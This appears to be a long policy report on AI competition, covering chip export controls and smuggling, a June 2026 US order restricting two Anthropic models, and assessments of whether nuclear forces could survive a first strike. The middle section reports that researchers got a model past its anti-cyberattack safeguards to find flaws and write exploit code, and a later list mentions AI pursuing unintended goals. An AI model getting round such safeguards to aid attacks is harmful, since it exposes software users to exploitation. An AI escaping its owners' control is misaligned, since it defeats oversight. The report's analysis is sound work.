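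On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in its third quarter but was no longer shipping them. A few days earlier, Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, had estimated that about 40,000 H200s had reached the mainland. The revenue suggests a higher number, since 40,000 chips would have had to sell for $60,000 each, and even Nvidia's much better B300 costs about $40,000. Some of the revenue could also have come from chips that Chinese companies bought but kept abroad.

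### Smuggled chips

Many more restricted chips seem to have reached China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had said were diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each was likely to sell, which gave a median of 700,000.

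The two methods support each other less than they seem to, because they draw on some of the same journalism and include some of the same chips. The biggest uncertainty in the first method is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI uses a range of 10 to 80 percent, with a central figure of 25 percent based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two cases account for most of the alleged diversions. In one, which involves $2.5 billion worth of servers, American prosecutors charged people connected with the server maker Supermicro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of them in an audit in late 2025, though it later said it had located substantially all. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal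 export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

### Rented chips

Renting chips was easier than smuggling them and usually legal. A Chinese company could use Nvidia chips in Malaysia over the internet, as long as neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company was headquartered in China. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could be raising China's computing power by more than 60 percent. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the AI computing power available to China.

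If so, evasion and renting have nearly doubled the computing power China would otherwise have. Computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles in about nine months, so evasion and renting may have shortened the delay the controls impose by roughly that much.

A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026 to stop much of the renting. It requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance. That equals about 760 H100s, a little over a third as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

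The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). It is too early to tell how well the rule works. A Chinese customer could try to split its work among several data centres, though the rule counts centres together if they are linked to work as one.

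Inspectors also can't see how a customer inside China uses a chip. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belong to a drone distributor, which got them from a subsidiary of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents.

### How Chinese chipmakers responded

Chinese companies have replaced much of what Nvidia used to sell in China. By 2025 they held 41 percent of China's AI server market, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 percent from a claimed peak of 95 percent in 2022, according to *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* (Tom's Hardware). Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* (DIGITIMES) forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.1 million advanced AI chips for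 data centres in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Huawei's chips will provide only as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100s that Nvidia's will equal. Huawei's best chip is about half as powerful as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting 384 chips into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's.

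Huawei's main shortage is memory. Half of its 2026 chips will use a slower kind of memory that China makes in large quantities. About a third will depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei has stockpiled or smuggled, and only 16 percent will have Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

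SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. This estimate is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast, since processors add little computing power without memory, but it means Chinese output could rise quickly once the memory shortage ends.

### How much time the controls have bought

The clearest evidence that withholding technology works predates 2022. In 2019, when TSMC still manufactured for Huawei, Huawei's Ascend 910 could in principle do about twice as many calculations per second as Nvidia's best AI chip. The US government cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Huawei's chips are now about four years behind Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects them to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Nvidia might have pulled ahead anyway, but Huawei's lack of access to TSMC's best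 manufacturing processes clearly explains much of the change.

The delay to Chinese AI models is much shorter, since the best ones are only months behind. Its size depends on how many chips China would have bought without the controls, which nobody can observe. At the usual growth rate, the controls have set China's total computing power back about fourteen months if it would otherwise have three times as much, or two and a half years if it would have ten times as much. The delay to models is probably shorter than either figure, because Chinese developers can copy American models and research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power.

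China's legal share of the world's computing power has fallen, a sign that the controls have had some effect. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling would bring this to about 8 percent.

Opponents of the controls reply that restricting sales makes China replace foreign chips sooner. When a Chinese company can't buy from Nvidia, it buys from Huawei, which can spend the money on developing better chips. Engineers also write their software for Huawei's chips, so they have less reason to switch back later. Huawei's growing revenue supports this argument.

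But China was trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022, and it refused most H200s when it could have bought them. This suggests that selling it more chips now would not stop that effort. The controls may have caused the refusal, though, since a buyer that has lost its supplier several times has good reason to want its own. If so, part of the harm that opponents warn about has already happened, and lifting the controls would not undo it.

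Egan and Michelle Nie think the United States should concentrate on restricting chipmaking equipment, because that limits what China can produce for years. Huawei's difficulties support their view, since the company designs competitive systems but cannot get enough good silicon or memory to build them in large numbers.

Whether the controls are worthwhile depends heavily on when AI becomes decisive. If that happens before 2030, China will probably have far fewer chips than the United States at that point, and a Chinese EUV machine built later won't matter much. If it takes until 2040, the controls may have given China a reason to build a complete chip industry that no coalition can cut off.

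### The first controls on an AI model

The United States could restrict chips because they are physical goods that have to be manufactured and shipped. In June 2026 it tried to restrict a product that customers use over the internet.

In April, Anthropic had already limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on its own initiative, through Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up a voluntary process for the government to examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before release, and expressly did not create a licensing requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

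According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

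Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report described in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026).

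Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing this, but if it is right, China already had the capabilities that the order withheld.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

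### What a company can do without its government

The order suggests that an American AI company cannot sell its best product abroad if the US government objects. Officials needed no new law and never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says they probably relied on a power to tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence for activities that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. The government had often used such letters for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never to cover every foreigner.

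No court has decided whether this was legal. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, perhaps because a lawsuit would have taken longer than eighteen days. Its separate dispute with the Pentagon also limited its leverage.

The government did not take the model or forbid Anthropic's American staff to use it for research. Continued research use would matter more than sales to a company that hoped to start an intelligence explosion. Losing its foreign employees' access could still slow the work, since many leading AI researchers come from abroad.

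The case gives less assurance that officials would notice a dangerous jump in ability. Anthropic had shown them the model before releasing it, but they acted only after another company reported a problem, and they needed more than two weeks of Anthropic's help to resolve it. A government can quickly stop a company from selling a model, but it may have to rely on that company to know when to do so.

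On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI was acting on a government request, whereas another leading company withdrew its models that month under a binding order.

The US government has not replaced these improvised measures with a general rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export category for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that created it. The November 2026 rule on rented chips formally removed the category. Officials who wanted to withhold another model would probably have to send another letter.

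### What withholding costs allies and customers

The June order applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian spy agency. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the American government, saying that losing the models had seriously harmed its business. HSF Kramer advised companies abroad that depend on American AI to plan for losing it suddenly.

The interruption will make Chinese open-weight models more attractive to some customers, because nobody can switch off a model they have downloaded. Stratfor warned that the restrictions could help Chinese companies win foreign sales. But the interruption was short, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models, so it may have changed few contracts. A longer or repeated ban would give customers much more reason to leave.

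Withholding a model also affects cyber defence, since early access to Mythos Preview helped American firms remove more of their software flaws. A leader that knows who is using its model can share this benefit with allies while keeping the model from rivals. An order barring all foreigners from using the model denies early access to allies' hospitals and power companies. Zhipu took only about five months to match part of Mythos Preview's hacking ability, so defenders who wait for general release may have little time to prepare.

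## Engineering assessments: whether nuclear forces can still survive a first strike

A follower far behind in chips and AI models can still refuse to submit if its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, told 80,000 Hours that a leader could take away this option by destroying the weapons before the follower fires them, disabling the command network that carries the order to fire, or shooting down whatever the follower launches. An attacker would probably combine all three, since each could make up for failures in the others.

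No government has attempted a first strike against a major nuclear power, and the best data are secret, so published assessments rely on physics, unclassified models and public budgets. They are better evidence of what an attacker would have to achieve than of how close anyone is to achieving it.

### Why destroying almost everything is not enough

Suppose a follower has 100 launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher. On average, five survive. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent.

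| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Missile defence makes the attacker's task easier. If five missiles survive and each faces a 90 percent chance of interception, there is still a 41 percent chance that at least one gets through. But the number of survivors varies. Each of the original 100 launchers has a 5 percent chance of surviving and its missile then has a 10 percent chance of getting through, for a combined chance of 0.5 percent, so the attacker escapes unharmed about 61 percent of the time. If the follower fired all 100 missiles first, the same defence would let through ten on average, so it is much more useful to a country that strikes first.

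These figures assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. A breakthrough in sensors would violate that assumption. Suppose the attacker relies on one new sensor that has a 95 percent chance of finding all 100 launchers and a 5 percent chance of finding none, perhaps because the follower has learned to fool it. Each launcher still has a 95 percent chance of being found, but the chance of finding all of them rises from 0.6 percent to 95 percent.

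The attacker would risk leaving all 100 launchers intact if the sensor failed, and it could not fully test the sensor beforehand against a rival doing everything it could to hide. A follower can also protect itself by keeping several kinds of force. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of destroying all the submarines, 90 percent for all the mobile launchers and 90 percent for all the silos, its chance of destroying everything would be about 73 percent, assuming the three outcomes were independent.

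A first strike may not need to be perfect, since the attacking leader might accept the loss of two cities but not twenty. Engineers can't predict that political judgment.

### Silos

Silo locations are already known, so AI can add little to finding them. The main threat to silos is the accuracy of incoming warheads. In the Belfer Center brief, Lieber and Press estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 90 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 2017, up from 9 percent in 1985. Accuracy improved because submarines could better determine their own position and their missiles had better guidance. They conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate an arsenal of 200 silos.

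By their figures, such a strike would still take many warheads. Aiming two at each silo would raise the chance of destroying it to 99 percent, if the warheads succeed or fail independently, but on average two of the 200 silos would survive. Aiming three at each would destroy all 200 about 82 percent of the time, but would take 600 warheads, more than half of those the United States had on submarines in 2022.

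A government can also fire its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive, which is called launch on warning. A land-based missile takes just under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes much less. Pimpale expects an attacker to use the faster missiles and to try to confuse the warning systems. The survival of missiles in silos may therefore depend on a leader deciding within minutes whether to launch, based on a warning that could be false.

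Greater accuracy can also reduce the number of people an attack would kill, because a warhead that lands closer to its target can be smaller. Pimpale thinks future weapons could reduce the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders less reluctant to order one.

### Submarines

A technological leader would have to find every missile submarine at sea, and AI might help by combining faint signals from many sensors. Sonar can pick up sound, magnetic detectors can sense a steel hull, and radar satellites can sometimes detect the disturbance a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale would add satellites that use lasers to search up to 200 metres below the surface in clear weather. Satellites would detect a submarine only now and then, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

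Stefanick (2025), who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, concludes instead in *Undersea nuclear forces* that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for at least 20 years. His main reason is that a noisy ocean is difficult to search.

A search over a large area involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a faint signal is a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, an algorithm that mistook noise for a submarine once in 100,000 times would raise ten false alarms an hour, or 240 a day, in a search for perhaps a dozen boats. Operators can make the algorithm less sensitive, but it will then miss more submarines. Better algorithms improve this trade-off without removing it.

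The submarine is also moving, and may enter an area that the searcher has just checked. In the standard formula for random search, the chance of finding it is

1 − e^(−n)

where n is the number of times the searcher has covered an area equal to the whole search zone. The chance is 63 percent after one full coverage and 95 percent after three. It takes nearly seven to reach 99.9 percent. The attacker must also keep track of each submarine it finds until it has found the rest. Stefanick expects a search for Chinese submarines to take many months if American boats do not trail them from the start.

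New sensors can also protect submarines. American boats hide in the open ocean, but China and Russia keep theirs closer to home in "bastions", waters they guard with aircraft, ships, mines and attack submarines. Sensors are much easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than near an enemy's, so Stefanick expects improvements to first help the side protecting the submarines. That side can also use decoys, some as simple as a loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine.

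Stefanick finds no public evidence that radar satellites can reliably track a missile submarine moving slowly at great depth. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies that people most often expect to expose submarines and found that only AI analysis of sonar recordings improved detection, and only gradually. NATO scientists found that ocean warming could sharply reduce sonar's range in the North Atlantic and the western Pacific, according to Environmental Health News' *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*.

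Others expect much faster change. Asia Times reports a forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, and describes Chinese articles claiming that a sensor network could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5 percent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, replied that this would take many layers of connected sensors. Even if the Chinese figure were right, an attacker facing eight submarines at sea would have about a one in three chance of missing at least one, assuming each submarine's survival is independent of the others'.

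Stefanick and Sanchez make the stronger argument about known technologies. Their evidence is a weaker guide to what a much more capable AI might invent, though any new detection method would still have to distinguish a quiet submarine from background noise.

### When the United States could follow Soviet submarines

Missile submarines have been trackable before. From about the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. Lieber and Press write that in some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt, according to research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green that Winter-Levy cites.

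The United States still could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale) describes a secret American study from 1983, which found that under generous assumptions the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. But the United States eventually deployed only 50 MX missiles with ten warheads each, enough to aim one warhead at little more than a third of the silos. Soviet submarines were also getting quieter and spending more time in defended waters close to home.

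This case is good evidence that one kind of force can remain vulnerable for years without its owner fully responding. It also shows that an attacker needs many weaknesses to exist at the same time. Repeating the effort would be harder today, partly because the United States had only 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

Around 1980, by contrast, Americans overestimated their own vulnerability. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) recounts their fear that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American silos. The United States would then be left with submarine missiles too inaccurate to hit Soviet silos, and a president might not dare to fire them at cities. But those missiles could still have destroyed the cities, so the Soviet Union could not have counted on escaping retaliation.

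### Mobile launchers

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites and drones, and can send their data to commanders much faster. Winter-Levy thinks the country probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI is well suited to examining them, especially since it can be trained on pictures of the launchers China parades through Beijing.

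A launcher can drive away after a satellite sees it. On open ground, the area it could have reached is

π(vt)²

where v is its speed and t is the time since the last sighting. Roads and terrain make the real area smaller. If AI halves the time an attacker needs to find and strike a launcher, the area falls to a quarter. In the unclassified studies Winter-Levy describes, the attacker covers this area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area leaves more warheads for other targets.

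The defender can respond cheaply and without AI as good as the attacker's. Doubling a launcher's speed again quadruples the area where it could be, although driving nuclear missiles fast causes accidents. Governments can also hang netting over roads, build decoys, or attack satellites in a crisis.

Mobility protects launchers only once they have left their bases. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, according to Pimpale, who therefore considers a surprise attack more feasible than one during a crisis. Many submarines are also in port at any given time. An arsenal can thus be much more vulnerable in peacetime than after a week of rising tension. A state that sees its rival pulling ahead can keep more of its forces on patrol, but this costs money and increases the risk of accidents.

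### Cutting the command network

An attacker could prevent retaliation without destroying every weapon if it left nobody able to order their use. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, aircraft and command bunkers. Some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Better AI would not help much against these bunkers, because they are harder to reach than to find.

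Hacking is more worrying, because recent models have become very good at finding software flaws and military networks probably contain some. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are adding AI to their nuclear command systems, which could give an attacker more software to exploit. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to gain full control of a rival's warning system but might delay or confuse it. A short delay could matter if it kept the rival's missiles in their silos until the attacker's warheads arrived.

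Winter-Levy doubts that an attacker could rely on a cyberattack. Governments use separate networks with different software, and some equipment is not digital. The attacker would have to keep its access for a long time without being discovered, and it could not test the attack on the real network without seeming to start a war. It could run a simulation instead, but the accuracy would depend on how much it knew about a secret system.

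Disabling a country's nuclear command network might not prevent retaliation, and could trigger it if the country has planned for the loss of its leadership. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a response if an attack destroyed its leadership.

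### Shooting down what survives

The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts each one's chance of a hit at 55 percent. Four interceptors aimed at the same warhead would stop it about 96 percent of the time if their failures were independent. This might be enough against a handful of simple missiles. But suppose five missiles survived a first strike and each carried four warheads. With two interceptors for each of the 20 warheads, an average of four would get through, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 1 percent.

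Decoys would make missile defense even harder. In space, a light balloon can travel alongside a heavy warhead, and it costs far less than another interceptor. AI could help tell decoys from warheads, but it needs reliable examples to learn from. Winter-Levy points out that a rival can hide its decoys or change how they behave in tests it knows others are watching.

Interceptors in orbit could avoid some of these problems by hitting a missile while its engine is still burning, before it releases warheads and decoys. The engine burns for only a few minutes, so an interceptor has to be nearby. But interceptors in orbit keep moving around the Earth, so at any moment most of them are too far away to reach the missile in time.

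The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that such a system would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. It would include 7,800 interceptors in orbit, but they could engage only ten missiles at once, or one for every 780 interceptors, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*. The budget office does not expect even this system to stop an all-out attack.

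A rival can also evade missile defences. Russia has developed the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon and the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik, and has deployed gliding warheads that manoeuvre on the way to their targets (CNAS, 2022).

### Could AI make defence cheaper than attack?

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar of the other's spending. In Pimpale's example, the follower's missile costs $1 million and the leader's interceptor costs $10 million, so the leader spends ten dollars to cancel one. If AI reduced the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the leader would spend ten cents to cancel each dollar, and the follower could no longer protect itself by building more missiles.

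The example requires the price of interceptors to fall a hundredfold. Elsewhere in the essay, Pimpale predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. If the leader needed several interceptors for each missile, the follower would still have the advantage.

Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration another 21 to 22 percent. AI could do much of this work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is the cost of what they sell, including materials, assembly and launch operations. Even if AI made research and administration free, total costs would still be about a third to a half of their present level. To cut total costs tenfold, the remaining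 costs would also have to drop by about 70 to 80 percent, and to cut them a hundredfold, by about 97 or 98 percent.

Space-based interceptors could become somewhat cheaper to build. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and testing, and companies spread that expense over few units. Large orders would lower the price, as would AI that did the engineering. Cheaper rockets alone would not be enough, because interceptors account for most of the expense, according to analysts cited in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025).

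A rich enough leader might not need to win the cost exchange. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The budget office's design assumes that each one costs $22 million and lasts five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. At that price, keeping 100,000 in orbit would cost $440 billion a year in replacements. If each interceptor cost a tenth as much, the total would be $44 billion a year, which the United States could afford.

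If capacity grew in proportion, those 100,000 interceptors could engage about 128 missiles at once. This would be too few to stop everything Russia could launch, but might be enough to stop the missiles that survived an effective first strike. The follower could respond by building more missiles. For each additional missile it could launch at the same time, the leader would need 780 more interceptors, costing $1.7 billion even after the tenfold reduction.

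### The follower's own AI

Pimpale's example holds the price of the follower's missile constant. If AI cut both sides' costs tenfold, the ratio would stay at ten to one. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would take two to five years to build what it needed for a disarming strike. The best public Chinese models are about three months behind American ones, so at today's gap China would have equally good engineering help from AI for most of that time. The example is much more plausible if the gap between private models has grown to years.

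Pimpale treats Russia only as a possible victim, because it has no significant AI industry, and expects it to depend on open-weight models several years behind the best. This looks too pessimistic about Russian access to AI, since open-weight models are currently only months behind, though Russia would also need the chips to run them. Russia already knows how to build missiles and decoys, and could make more of them without AI.

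Having to manufacture and test weapons would also slow a leader down. Pimpale acknowledges that even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments. Keeping 100,000 interceptors in orbit would mean building and launching 20,000 a year, or about 55 a day. Motor problems delayed the Next Generation Interceptor, which the United States is developing for its ground-based defences, by 18 months, according to *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026). AI might have found a better design sooner, but engineers would still have had to build and fire the motor.

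### What Golden Dome has built so far

Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is the best available test of how quickly a leading state can turn such plans into hardware. The order called for protection against missiles from every kind of adversary. But in September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said it would concentrate on attacks by weaker states and surprise attacks on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

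The first stage, due in 2028, mostly connects existing equipment. The second is due in 2035 and depends on new technology. Twelve companies have passed the first of four development milestones for interceptors in orbit. That milestone involved ground tests of parts such as propulsion and data links. Flight tests are to begin in 2027. The Space Force will order a full constellation only if Guetlein's office considers it feasible.

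Guetlein estimates the programme will cost $185 billion over ten years, less than a sixth of the budget office's estimate, and says outside analysts don't understand the design. The Pentagon refused to brief the budget office, so outsiders can't check his figure. The two estimates may be for different systems, and a cheaper system would probably stop fewer missiles.

The programme's funding is also uncertain. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Congress has provided nearly $25 billion and that the command software has passed several tests. But the Pentagon asked for most of the next year's money through a special bill that may never pass. Senators proposed $9.4 billion in ordinary funding, a little over half of what the Pentagon sought from that bill. In August, Guetlein warned that the funding dispute put the programme at risk.

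Golden Dome's progress so far doesn't support the idea that the United States will soon be able to stop a large retaliatory strike. It is weaker evidence about the mid-2030s, because AI may be doing much more of the engineering by then, though Congress would still have to pay for the system.

### Which advances a follower would notice

Anyone with a telescope could see thousands of new interceptors in orbit. Stefanick similarly expects other countries to notice a worldwide network for tracking submarines, and to prepare decoys and jamming well before it is complete. A follower would have years to respond to projects this large, but might respond slowly.

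A leader could hide better software much more easily. If an AI found a way to locate mobile launchers in satellite images that the United States already had, nothing visible would change. Winter-Levy thinks rivals might not know about such a breakthrough until it was too late to respond. A software breakthrough is probably the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to matter, because it avoids construction delays.

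But AI also helps defenders deceive attackers. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, co-wrote a 2018 paper warning that AI could help an attacker find hidden missiles, which RAND's summary, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), presents as a danger for the coming decades. Geist has since emphasised that AI can also generate convincing false signals, so more data may leave an attacker less certain, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. An attacker would have to know that its software had detected every deception, including kinds it had never encountered.

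### How exposed each arsenal is

| Country | Submarines | Land-based missiles | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very quiet, in open ocean | 400 in silos, none mobile | Silos and boats in port |
| Russia | 11 boats in 2023, mostly in guarded waters | Silos and mobile launchers | Forces at base; NATO bases nearby |
| China | Fewer boats, probably noisier | Silos and mobile launchers | Forces at base; noisier boats |
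| Britain | Four boats, usually one at sea | None | Dependence on one boat |
| North Korea | No proven force | Mostly mobile launchers | Few missiles |

The United States is the least exposed to a first strike. Stefanick calls its submarines at sea "essentially invulnerable", and they carry most of its deployed warheads. Lieber and Press's broader argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy gives little reason to doubt this. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected in *New Era or New Error?* that Lieber and Press had offered no valid technical basis for applying the argument to American submarines. An attacker would also have to consider Britain and France, which have promised to defend the United States and have their own submarines.

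Russia has the widest variety of forces, so an attacker would need several unrelated breakthroughs. Its newest submarines may be almost as quiet as American ones. But Finland joined NATO in 2023, which put some Russian submarine bases within 200 kilometres of the alliance's territory. Russia also depends on guarded waters for its submarines, which ties up ships and aircraft it could use elsewhere.

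China's submarines are probably easier to find than Russia's, though a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough for the United States to be sure of locating them in a crisis. The United States would also need many of its attack submarines for other missions in a war over Taiwan. Horowitz (2026) calls China's current expansion of its undersea forces perhaps the most consequential by any country since the Cold War. China has also built hundreds of new silos, so an attacker would have more targets to destroy, although its tools are improving too.

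Britain's arsenal shows the danger of having few targets. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of sinking the one submarine Britain has at sea would have a 90 percent chance of destroying its whole patrolling force. To have the same chance of destroying 100 independent launchers, the attacker would need a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one. Finding the submarine would still be extremely difficult.

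Lieber and Press expect the gap between strong and weak arsenals to widen, because a large power can afford more missiles, better hiding places and regular patrols. North Korea is probably the most exposed of the countries in the table. It has few long-range missiles, and the United States is building defences specifically against attacks of that size. But many of North Korea's shorter-range missiles can reach South Korea and Japan, so an attacker that protected its own cities completely could still lose its allies' cities.

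## Strategic theory: what a lead buys against a nuclear-armed rival

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but have had little success in making it do anything it strongly opposes. That gap is ten times as large as the one Sytsma looked for in the RAND simulation, and North Korea's nuclear arsenal is among the weakest in the world. Strategic theorists try to explain why such a large lead gives so little leverage, and whether a lead in AI would give more. They rely mostly on reasoning about incentives, because no new technology has ever suddenly disarmed a nuclear power.

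### Turning better AI into power

Jacob Stokes, who wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS, lists five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

1. Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity.
2. More influence over the information that people around the world see.
3. New military capabilities.
4. Large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which the AI pursues goals its owner didn't intend.
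5. Political effects that follow from the technology.

Losing control of an AGI would weaken the country that built it, perhaps disastrously. The political effects of AGI could also hurt that country. For example, a government whose citizens had lost their jobs to AI might spend much of its new wealth on keeping order at home.

Only new military capabilities could directly threaten a rival's nuclear forces, and AI may help less in war than its builders expect. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that armies try to be unpredictable, which limits how often even a perfect intelligence could outwit them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, nobody can expect to win more than a third of the rounds against an opponent who chooses at random. An AI might have devised the plan Germany used to defeat France in 1940, but it would still have been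 a gamble, because the Allies could have encircled the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner.

In Ukraine, both sides have answered new drones with jamming and nets. A leader would therefore have to keep replacing its best weapons, and could do so only as fast as its factories allowed. Weisiger's argument applies best to wars between well-matched armies, and he accepts that an army using advanced AI would have an even greater advantage over one unprepared for modern war.

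The size of the lead matters too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions the idea that AI will become so good that its owner can dominate anyone with a slightly worse system. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. The best public Chinese models are about three months behind the American ones, so China today looks more like the country at step 29. An intelligence explosion could widen the gap quickly, but it would also give developers less time to make sure they could control their systems.

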